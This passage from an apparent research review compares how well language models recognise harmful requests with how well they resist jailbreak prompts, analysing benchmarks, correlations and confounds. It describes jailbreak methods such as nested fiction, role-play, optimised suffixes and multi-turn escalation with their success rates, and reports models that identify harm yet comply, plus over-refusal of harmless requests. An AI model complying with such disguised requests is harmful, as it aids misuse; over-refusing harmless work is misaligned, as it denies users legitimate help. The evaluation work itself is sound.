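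Mou and colleagues conclude that most models do worse at judging than at answering. Their table supports this for plain requests but not for jailbreak prompts. Seven of the 13 models failed less often when choosing between replies than when answering jailbreak prompts. Qwen1.5-14B made the wrong choice 8% of the time but gave harmful answers to 40% of the jailbreak prompts. *SDGO* (2025) also reports this mismatch under jailbreak prompts, where models judge a request harmful and still answer it.

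The harmful replies are another hint of this. When the team sorted the failures of five models, between a third and a half of the harmful replies to jailbreak prompts included an ethical or legal warning. Some of these warnings, like those in the terrorism pilot, may be stock phrases.

The Llama models' good resistance also depended on the attack. In an extra test with two prompt templates from PAIR, a method in which one model refines attacks on another, Llama 2-7B failed 44% of the time and Qwen1.5-7B 24%. Qwen1.5-7B had failed more often than Llama 2-7B on the original six types.

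Mou and colleagues also varied the instructions around the requests, for example by adding a "role-oriented prompt", a system prompt that describes the model as an AI assistant. This lowered the jailbreak failure rate of all 13 models, from 47% to 26% in Mistral-7B and from 12% to 4% in Llama 2-7B. A short description of the model's job is unlikely to have taught it anything about harm, so resistance can change a good deal while the ability to recognise harm stays the same. The prompt could, however, have led the model to use that ability more often. The team didn't check this by repeating the judging tests with the same system prompt.

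### How much of the mismatch comes from the format

A model that can recognise a harmful reply may still score badly on a judging test because it favours one option, misreads the instructions or refuses to engage with the text. If that explains the low scores, the benchmarks underestimate how well the models judge, and some models that appear to refuse harmful requests without recognising harm can recognise it.

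Some of the results fit this explanation. Because Fake Alignment requires the right choice in both option orders, a model that guesses will pass 25% of the time. ChatGLM2-6B, Baichuan2-7B and MOSS-SFT all scored below 25%, so their scores are weak evidence of what they recognise. This also weakens the training experiment, because both of its models are among these three.

The wording of the question also affects scores. The standard prompt in Fake Alignment asked which answer was better, and a model might take "better" to mean more helpful. In another version, Wang and colleagues asked the models to assess whether each option was safe and then choose the safer one. The average score rose from 51% to 58% and Vicuna-7B's from 25% to 51%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 96% to 84%. In SG-Bench, by contrast, asking for reasoning before the verdict made most models judge worse.

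Adding three worked examples to the prompt had a larger effect in SG-Bench, cutting Llama 3-8B's wrong choices from 66% to 23% and ChatGLM3-6B's labelling errors from 50% to 15%. Three examples can show a model what kind of answer the test requires, but they can't teach it much about what is harmful, so ChatGLM3-6B could evidently recognise many more harmful replies than its first labelling score suggested. Without any examples, it had also chosen the safe reply 91% of the time but labelled the same replies no better than chance.

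Some apparent errors of judgement were refusals. Llama 2-13B refused to answer 14% of the multiple-choice questions, which accounts for nearly half of its 32% failure rate. Refusals explain few of Llama 2-7B's failures, since it refused to answer under 4% of the questions and chose the wrong answer in 53%.

But the format is probably not the whole explanation, because the models in Fake Alignment did almost as well on multiple-choice science questions as on open-ended ones. Mou and colleagues also measured how far apart the internal representations of harmful and harmless replies were in four of their models, relative to the spread within each group. Ranking the models from clearest to weakest separation gave exactly the same order as ranking them from fewest to most judging errors. Four models could line up this way by chance one time in 24, but the result suggests that some of the models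 that judged poorly really did distinguish the two kinds of reply less clearly.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of the effect of format. Gringras preregistered the main study, which covers six leading models as of February 2026. A smaller experiment compared formats by giving five of these models 220 items, each with and without answer options. Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting the data but didn't register it.

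| What the items test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The percentages are the share of safe or correct answers. Removing the answer options raised safety scores by about 5 to 20 points but lowered general-knowledge scores. So even much newer models score lower on safety in multiple-choice tests than in open-ended tests of the same items, and this isn't because they find multiple choice harder in general.

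Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the measurement as a whole rather than to any change in the models' safety. The items also don't require models to judge whether a request is harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much format affects recognition scores.

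The average gap in Fake Alignment is 44 points, so a format effect of 5 to 20 points would explain less than half of it. The comparison is rough, because the small models of 2023 probably handled unfamiliar formats less well than the leading models of 2026, and the rule about option order made the earlier test harder to pass.

The effect of a test's format varies between models, so it can distort comparisons between them. In Gringras's experiment, removing the answer options from the sycophancy items raised GPT-5.2's score by 3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 33. GPT-5.2 came first with the options and Opus came first without them. A change of format could also change the measured correlation between recognition and resistance, even if neither ability had changed.

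The choice of scorer seems to affect rankings less than the choice of format. Mou and colleagues had four judges score six models' replies to jailbreak prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate ranged from 15% to 39% depending on the judge, but all four judges ranked the six models in the same order. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) took five benchmarks and paired each one's prompts with the scoring method of every benchmark in the set. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but fine-tuned models moved considerably.

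### Judging without multiple choice in recent models

One way around the format problem is to have the model explain the harm in its own words. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety for Whom?* with seven open and three closed models that take in video and speech. The 2,902 test cases imitate someone who wears smart glasses and asks for help with something harmful. The requests aren't jailbreak prompts, but the models still gave unsafe answers, from about 46% of the time for one Gemini model to 87% for the weakest open model.

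To test understanding, the researchers asked each model what the user wanted to do and, separately, whether that could cause harm, to whom, how and with what result. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with a reference. A model counted as understanding a request if it got the action right and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. These verdicts matched those of human readers with an average accuracy of 89% across understood and misunderstood cases.

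The models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Recognition clearly goes with refusal here, although some of the difference may arise because stronger models do better at both. The 24.4% also supports the older benchmarks' main finding, that models refuse many requests whose harm they can't correctly describe, and it doesn't rely on multiple choice.

Poor understanding can make a model look safer. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) compared two models with versions trained to reason better, using harmful requests that a model has to piece together from several images. The versions that understood the prompts better also gave more harmful answers, so the paper suggests that some models seem safe only because they don't understand what the user wants. Counting such failures as resistance would produce a negative correlation between recognition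 and resistance that has nothing to do with safety training.

Han and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch. The models helped with about half of the requests whose harm they could describe correctly, even without a jailbreak prompt.

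## Five open models tested as both judge and respondent

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding and colleagues looked for the same mismatch with jailbreak prompts. They gave five open models the same 500 nested-scenario prompts twice, once to judge and once to answer.

| Model | Judged harmful | Answered safely | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57 |
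| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62 |

Qwen2.5-72B recognised all 500 prompts as harmful but gave harmful answers to 79% of them. Llama-3.1-8B failed to recognise a third of the prompts, more than any other model tested, but was the most resistant to jailbreaks. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may score differently.

Larger models recognised more harm than smaller ones from the same developer, but they didn't consistently resist more jailbreaks. As model size increased, resistance rose from 8% to 21% in Qwen but fell from 53% to 35% in Llama. *SDGO*, a follow-up with the same lead author, added GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 to the five and found a large gap between recognition and resistance in almost all seven models.

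### Ranking the five models

A rank correlation shows whether the models that were better at recognising harmful content were also better at resisting jailbreak prompts. In the table below, d is a model's rank for recognition minus its rank for resistance.

| Model | Recognition rank | Resistance rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
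| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences sum to 26. With n for the number of models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.30

Among the five models, those that were better at recognising harmful content tended to be slightly less resistant to jailbreak prompts, but this could easily be due to chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 82 of those give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so two unrelated rankings would produce one about 68% of the time. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the usual 5% level.

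The result also depends heavily on individual models. Removing Llama-3.1-8B changes the correlation from −0.30 to +0.40. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B differ in recognition by only about six prompts, and swapping their ranks would change the five-model correlation to −0.10. The five models aren't independent cases either, because they come from only three developers, and models from the same developer probably share much of their training.

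I wouldn't read the minus sign as evidence that recognition gets in the way of resistance.

 The data are equally compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship among models in general.

### Recognised and missed prompts within each model

Each model both judged and answered every prompt, so the results also show whether a given model resists more often when it recognises the harm. Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into four groups by whether the model judged the prompt harmful and whether its answer was safe. The shares below are calculated from those groups.

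| Model | Prompts missed (of 500) | Safe answers when recognised | Safe answers when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 165 | 60% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 40 | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 80 | 6% | 14% |

Both Llama models answered safely much more often on the prompts they recognised, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B shows the reverse, but its 14% is only about 11 prompts. Gemma-2-9B missed about six prompts and Qwen2.5-72B missed none, so they can't be compared this way.

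The two Llama models show how recognition can go with resistance inside each model but not between models. Let r be the share of prompts a model recognises, s the share of those it answers safely, and m the share of missed prompts it answers safely. Then:

Resistance = r × s + (1 − r) × m

For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.38, or about 53%. For Llama-3.1-70B it gives 0.92 × 0.38 + 0.08 × 0.07, or about 35%. The larger model recognises far more prompts, but it acts on that recognition so much less often that its overall rate is lower.

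If Llama-3.1-8B recognised 92% of the prompts and otherwise behaved as before, its resistance would rise only from 53% to about 58%. Even with perfect recognition, its resistance would be at most 60%, and Llama-3.1-70B's at most 38%. These estimates assume that a model would treat newly recognised prompts like the ones it already recognises. Most of the room for improvement is in s.

The link between recognising harm and answering safely is barely visible when the five models' results are pooled. Across all 2,500 answers, about 31% were safe when the model had recognised the harm, and between 26% and 29% were safe when it had missed it. Qwen lowers the first figure because it often recognised the harm but still gave a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B raises the second because it accounts for most of the missed prompts and answered many of them safely.

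Further training can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests while leaving its ability to recognise harm almost intact. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares ordinary Qwen and Llama models with versions altered to comply with harmful requests. The versions altered by reinforcement learning carried out direct harmful requests, but still rated them as serious policy violations, much as the original models did. The versions altered by training on example answers also lost much of their ability to judge harm.

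*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar change after training unrelated to harm. Several open models gave harmful answers to under 5% of a set of harmful requests before they were trained to reason, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into complying, it still identified the request as harmful in its reasoning. Both results show how two models could recognise harm about equally well but differ greatly in resistance, though neither involves a jailbreak prompt.

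The link within the Llama models doesn't prove that recognition causes them to refuse. Some prompts may hide the harm less well, which would make them easier to recognise and also easier to refuse for some other reason. A safe answer also isn't always a refusal. A model that misses the harm may fill in the story or table with something innocent, which could explain some of the safe answers to missed prompts.

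### The same comparison with other attacks

*SDGO* allows the same calculation for two of the models on 480 prompts, split evenly among four types of attack. Llama-3.1-8B answered safely on about 71% of the prompts it recognised as harmful and 54% of those it missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 17% and 24%. For each model, the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier calculation.

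On a second set of 300 prompts, Qwen's difference reversed. It answered safely on between 51% and 57% of the prompts it recognised as harmful, and between 28% and 34% of those it missed, depending on how the published averages weight the attacks. Two of the four attacks in this set were weaker, succeeding against Qwen 32% and 20% of the time, compared with 80% and 72% for the other two. If Qwen also found the weaker attacks easier to recognise, combining all four would create a link between recognition and safe answers even if there were none within each attack.

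Llama-3.1-8B's gap also depends on the framing. The gap was 66 points instead of 14 on nested fiction, where the model resisted only 34% of the prompts.

That 34% safe rate may not be stable, however. In *SDGO*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 2% of 120 nested-fiction prompts, so even perfect recognition would leave almost no gap. The attack still worked on Qwen2.5-7B, which gave harmful answers to 88% of the prompts. Chance can't explain the difference between 34% and 98% safe, so the two tests probably differed in their templates, settings or scoring.

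### What happens when harmless prompts are added

All 500 prompts in the main test are harmful, and adding harmless ones can change which model looks best at recognition. In an invented example, three models each judge 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones in the same kind of wrapper, and then answer the harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct verdicts (of 200) | Resistance |
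|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 90 | 108 | 20% |
| B | 90 | 20 | 170 | 50% |
| C | 72 | 6 | 166 | 40% |

On harmful prompts alone, the order for recognition is A, B, C, and its correlation with resistance is −0.5. A ranks first only because it flagged nearly everything. Counting all the verdicts changes the order to B, C, A, which matches the order for resistance and raises the correlation to +1.

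Real data show that the correction can also be in the opposite direction. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested three of the same models on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts that included jailbreak-style ones. The table adds d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the resistance that Ding and colleagues measured.

| Model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | Resistance to nested scenarios |
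|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 25% | 1.85 | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 68% | 0.34 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% | 1.79 | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks second when only harmful prompts are counted, but last by d′, which also takes harmless prompts into account. The correlation with resistance is +0.5 on the first measure and −0.5 on the second. Three models are too few to establish either figure, but the change of sign shows that the result depends heavily on whether harmless prompts are included. The results also suggest that Gemma didn't score 99% in the main test just by flagging everything, since it left three quarters of Hu's harmless prompts unflagged.

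The gap between flagging and refusing is also an imperfect measure of a model's failure to act on harm it recognises, because the gap appears on harmless requests too. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound alarming. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of these as unsafe, but in *SDGO* the same model refused only 6% of them, a difference of about 91 points. A model that answers a request it flagged may have flagged it wrongly, or it may use a lower threshold for harm when judging requests than when deciding whether to refuse them.

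### The question, the prompts and the judge

The judging question directs the model's attention to harm. In *SDGO*, the model must judge whether a request contains "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content" and can give only two answers. This wording is broad enough to cover an acceptable crime story, since the story contains something negative.

Small changes to the question can greatly change a model's results. When Hu reworded the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters attached to the two options cut them to 33%. The same swap raised the model's d′ on the jailbreak-style set from 0.34 to about 1.5, so the format caused much of its low score there. The gaps Ding and colleagues found could also have been wider or narrower with a different question.

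Prompt selection may also have widened the gaps. The nested-scenario method, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), was designed to keep a prompt only if a language model called the reworded request harmful and a target model then gave a harmful answer. If the 500 prompts passed through the same filter, they were chosen partly because a model had recognised them as harmful and partly because they had already worked on some model. A random sample of jailbreak attempts would probably show lower recognition and higher resistance.

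But the filter checks the request before nesting, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the finished prompt as harmful. In 2023, Ding and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 recognised only about 18% of such prompts when asked, while GPT-4 recognised about 89%. Of these two long-superseded models, GPT-4 also resisted more of the prompts, though it still gave harmful answers 59% of the time.

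High recognition rates may not hold for other disguises. *BreakFun* (2025) reports that three newer open models, acting as judges, flagged only 50% to 70% of harmful prompts that were disguised in a different way. With a disguise like that, failures of recognition could account for a larger share of the harmful answers, and making the model judge a request before answering it could be a less effective defence.

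The main test also relied on a single judge to decide which answers were safe. The same team's other tests of nested scenarios suggest how much this could matter. Llama-3.1-8B's resistance was 10% by keyword count on 50 requests, 40% on the 120 prompts in *SDGO*, which GPT-4o scored, and 53% in the main test. Qwen2.5-7B's was 0%, 7% and 8%. The prompts also differed, so the judge doesn't account for all of the variation. Llama resisted more often than Qwen in all three tests, so their order is more reliable than the size of either model's gap.

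## What goes with resistance across large samples of models

Ding and colleagues tested five models, too few to show whether recognition and resistance are correlated. Several teams have since compared dozens of models, and in some cases more than a hundred. Most measured something related to recognition, such as general knowledge or behaviour on other safety tests, rather than recognition itself.

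### Three traits behind eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V4, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats the models as pupils and the prompts as exam questions (items). Each model has a position θ on some trait. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The chance that a model passes an item is:

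P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model at θ = 1 passes it half the time, a model at θ = 2 passes 88% of the time, and a model at θ = 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the models at θ = 2 and θ = 0 would pass 62% and 38% of the time, and the item would be much less useful for telling the models apart. A program estimates the positions, difficulties and discriminations together from the table of passes and failures.

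Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this separately for each benchmark, which gave every model eight positions. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between the eight. The 134 models with complete scores entered this step. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models and three traits explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness covers three sets of harmful requests, including one that tests whether models still refuse when the style of the request changes. A test of over-refusal sits at the opposite end, because strict models do badly on it.
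- Truthfulness covers a test of common misconceptions and another set of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, the collection of plain harmful requests that Ding and colleagues drew on, and Health-ORSC, a test of over-refusal and safe answers on health topics.

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Strictness and contextual harm therefore share about 42% of their variation (0.65 squared).

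The 0.65 correlation is between two kinds of answering behaviour, because the "contextual harm" trait comes from how models answer requests. None of the eight benchmarks asks a model to judge whether anything is harmful, so despite the trait's name, the correlation is not good evidence that recognition goes with resistance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the trait names only summarise which benchmarks group together. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight scored by matching strings of text, so the third trait may partly reflect the scoring method. A second analysis, fitted directly to the individual prompts, firmly supported two traits and gave weaker support for a third.

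Models that were stricter on harmful requests also tended to over-refuse. Their positions on two of the harmful-request benchmarks had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with their willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One possible reason is that several of those models almost never complied with harmful requests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

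### When nearly every model scores near the top

The same problem can hide a link between recognition and resistance. Suppose that models' true recognition rates have a mean of 98% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that a test measures them with 100 harmful prompts. The random choice of prompts adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so most of the variation in scores is noise. The reliability of the scores, or the share of their variance that is real, is 1² / (1² + 1.4²), or about 0.34. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.70 with resistance would appear as about 0.41.

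A harder test would be much more reliable. If the true rates were spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test of 100 prompts would have a reliability of about 0.91, and the observed correlation would be 0.67. Adding prompts to the easy test would also reduce the noise.

Refusal tests have already reached this point. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined a public leaderboard of 81 models and found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of its four sets of harmful requests. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well. (Closed models averaged 78% on it and open ones 51%.)

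HarmBench contains both direct requests and requests embedded in a longer scenario. Stewart and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.785 between models' underlying resistance to the two types. Treating resistance as two traits predicted models' results slightly better than treating it as one. Models that refuse more direct requests therefore usually refuse more embedded ones too, but one score can't reliably replace the other. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly treats baseline safety and jailbreak resistance as related but separate properties.

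### Size, general knowledge and the type of attack

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open models from 15 families, all with 5 billion parameters or fewer. They tried 70 harmful questions with each of 12 methods, one of which was asking the question directly. They used a trained classifier to label replies as harmful or not.

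Model size was almost unrelated to average attack success rate (rank correlation +0.11). Training seems to matter more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had an average attack success rate of 29%, while two other models of that size, trained on R1-style reasoning that covered safety, averaged 7% and 2%.

Models with more general knowledge tended to be more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others. Wang, He and colleagues measured this knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects.

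| Type of prompt | Correlation of MMLU score with attack success |
|---|---|
| The plain harmful request | −0.71 |
| Request with an added string of characters, found by optimisation | −0.60 |
| Conversation that starts harmlessly and moves towards the request | +0.54 |
| Elaborate template with an optimised ending | +0.55 |

More knowledgeable models complied less often with plain requests and more often with the two attacks that take some skill to follow. An average over all the attacks would mix these opposite relations together. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, taken from the published results, show how this can happen with size:

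| Model | Plain request | Elaborate template | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |

The rank correlation between size and attack success is −1 for plain requests, +1 for the template and −0.5 for the average. Three models are too few to support a general conclusion about size, but the average hides two clear and opposite patterns. The correlation between recognition scores and resistance could also change direction with the type of attack, so researchers need to calculate it separately for each type.

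Wang, He and colleagues think that weaker models often resist complicated attacks because they can't follow them. They had another model rate how relevant each reply was to the harmful goal. The model families that best resisted complex attacks also gave the least relevant replies, and their replies lost the most relevance when a jailbreak replaced the plain request. In one family, plain requests succeeded more than half the time, but the conversational attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

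This kind of resistance disappears if researchers count refusals instead of harmful answers. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests disguised by changing how they were written. The models refused 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they could recover and 8.1% of the rest. On harmful requests in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, the models that refused more were also the ones that engaged more with harmless Arabizi, with a correlation of 0.96. An off-topic reply counts as a success for the model when the measure is attack success, but it doesn't count as a refusal. Understanding can therefore look bad for safety on one measure and good on the other, even if the models behave in the same way. (It was far from enough in this case, since the models still didn't refuse 82% of the requests they could understand.)

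### Why general knowledge is only a proxy

A model needs some knowledge to recognise harm, such as enough chemistry to identify a dangerous mixture. But MMLU has no questions about whether to help someone, and models with high scores also tend to differ in other ways, such as following instructions better. If complicated attacks succeed more often against more knowledgeable models, this could be because those models follow the attacker's instructions better, regardless of how well they recognise harm.

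General capability can also raise a safety score without any change in safety training. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed checking for this by correlating a safety benchmark with general capability across models and treating a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark mostly measures capability. The small models' resistance to plain requests has a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, so this check would cast doubt on it as a measure of safety.

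*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured both knowledge and a form of recognition in up to 22 open and closed models released in 2024 and 2025. For recognition, it used R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, knowledge, as measured by MMLU, was a fair proxy for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records (correlation 0.71). It was a poor proxy for specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe (correlation 0.16).

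### Judging compared with resisting

The same team also tested the models' resistance, so their work is the closest thing to a direct test of the question in a larger sample, although the models judged agent records rather than the jailbreak prompts. The team put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates, and separately had the models attempt the harmful multi-step tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. The table gives each score's rank correlation with safety under the jailbreak templates. The last three rows are adjusted for general knowledge, measured by MMLU and a harder science test.

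| Score | Correlation with jailbreak safety | Models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.08 | 21 |
| Judging records, balanced accuracy | −0.20 | 20 |
| Judging records, specificity | −0.11 | 20 |
| Not carrying out harmful agent tasks | +0.72 | 19 |

A model's behaviour on one set of harmful requests predicted its behaviour on another far better than how well it judged records did. This is partly because the two behavioural tests measure much the same thing, as Wang, Han and colleagues point out. The correlations between judging and behaviour are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for specificity runs from −0.73 to +0.56, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction.

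Here too, the correlation depended on the choice of attack. Under one template, a role-play, half of the 22 models refused every request and so tied for most resistant. Using only that template lowered the correlation in the last row from 0.72 to 0.50.

A small sample of models can easily give a misleading correlation. In an early result from the project, with seven models, specificity and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that judged harmless records well were less safe. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

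Even with 18 models, a few can change the result substantially. The correlation between balanced accuracy and safety on AgentHarm, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.10. The three safest models, Llama-3.1-8B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, were also the three worst judges, with balanced accuracies of 0.51 to 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50. Without them, the correlation rises to about +0.55.

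Leaving out three models after seeing their scores cannot establish a positive relation, but there are reasons to doubt that good safety training alone made these three safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which raises weak models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. If failed attempts and over-refusal explain the three models' high scores, including them could obscure a positive relation among the other models.

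### Models from the same family

Models from one developer aren't independent cases, and this can distort a correlation. In an invented example, developer A's four models recognise 88%, 90%, 92% and 94% of harmful prompts and resist 80%, 84%, 84% and 80% of jailbreak prompts. Developer B's recognise 68%, 70%, 72% and 74% and resist 40%, 44%, 44% and 40%. The correlation between recognition and resistance is about 0.97 across all eight models, but zero within each developer's four.

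Among each developer's models, the correlation between recognition and resistance is exactly zero. Across all eight models it is 0.97, and a correlation that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the models were independent. But there are effectively only two observations, one for each developer, and a line can always be drawn through two points. The example shows only that A's models score higher than B's on both measures.

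An experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, shows how much relatedness between models matters for jailbreaks. They used 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, from three separate training runs on each of 25 different collections of text. They gave each base model the same kind of safety training twice, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated these rates between pairs of models.

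| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same base are vulnerable to much the same prompts, so they count as little more than one observation when studying which prompts work. Models trained in separate runs on the same text differed much more, and the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of those pairs. The training text had more influence on how often a model failed overall than on which prompts worked, accounting for about 49% of the variation in the failure rate. The experiment used only very small models, so the figures may differ for large ones.

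Many samples contain closely related models. The 59 small models include 12 from Qwen and seven versions of TinyLlama, all the same size, so they provide much less independent evidence than 59 unrelated models would. Wang, Han and colleagues accounted for this by resampling each developer's models as a group instead of individually. Their correlation of 0.72 between the two behavioural tests then had a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Among developers with at least three models, differences between developers also accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak safety that general knowledge did not explain.

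### Predicting resistance from a few answers

An evaluator who only wants to know which models are vulnerable may not need a recognition score. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted each model's vulnerability from a few of its answers. They used 79 models from many developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and small open models, and 2,622 prompts, most of them attacks.

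Their method gives a new model a few prompts from the collection and converts its answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It does the same for models that have already taken the full test, then places all the models on a map where those with similar answers are close together. It predicts the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours. The main version combines this prediction with the share of the few prompts that worked on the new model.

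Helm and colleagues tested the predictions by repeatedly using 50 models to predict attack success for the other 29. On a measure of how well the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing about 0.25, the combined method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50. With only five prompts, it predicted attack success more accurately than using the average for other models from the same provider. Adding a simple form of item response theory reduced the average error with five prompts to about 11 percentage points.

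To be a useful substitute for jailbreak attacks, a recognition quiz would have to predict resistance better than this, since ten attack prompts cost almost nothing to run. Some attacks may be too dangerous or laborious to try, but the map could be used in those cases too. When Helm and colleagues built it only from answers to harmless prompts, it predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts did.

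That result also makes any correlation between recognition and resistance harder to interpret. A model's answers to harmless prompts contain no judgement of harm, but they can be used to predict its vulnerability because they reflect how it was trained. A recognition score could predict resistance for the same reason. Researchers could check whether recognition adds anything by including it in a predictor like this one and seeing whether the errors shrink. They would need to test the predictor on models from developers it had never seen, because Helm and colleagues split their models at random, which can put closely related models in both the training and test sets.

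## Role-play tests in which the model's reasoning can be read

Most of the recognition scores so far come from asking a model whether something is harmful, and the question may prompt the judgement. Some models write a passage of reasoning, called a thinking trace, before they answer. Researchers can read the trace to see whether the model mentions the harm without being asked about it.

In *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026), Qin, Lian and colleagues did this with role-play jailbreaks. Their benchmark, MD-Trace, uses 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. The characters and levels come from *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) by Yi, Jiang and colleagues, who studied how well models play villains.

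The team started with 60 harmful requests that use persuasion, such as appeals to authority. For each character, a program picked ten related requests, a language model chose the five that suited the character best, and people checked the pairs. This gave 400 cases, 100 at each moral level. The eight models received the requests in three forms: alone, with a description of the character, and rewritten as scenes from the character's world with the same harmful goal.

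### How the judge scored compliance and awareness

GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply complied with the harmful request. Two of the researchers labelled 200 samples by hand, and their labels agreed well with the judge's (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A second judging model gave nearly the same average success rate on 400 cases, 39.2% compared with 38.5%.

To score risk awareness, the judge read the character, the task and the thinking trace. It had to decide whether the model identified the request as harmful, illegal or against safety policy, and quote the evidence. Implicit mentions also counted. A model's awareness score is the share of its traces in which the judge found that it had identified the request this way.

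Risk awareness in a trace differs slightly from recognition as used so far, because nobody asked the model whether the request was harmful. A model whose trace never mentions harm might still have labelled the request harmful if asked. The researchers also don't report separately how well the judge agreed with people on risk awareness, so these scores are less certain than the success rates.

### The same model as hero and villain

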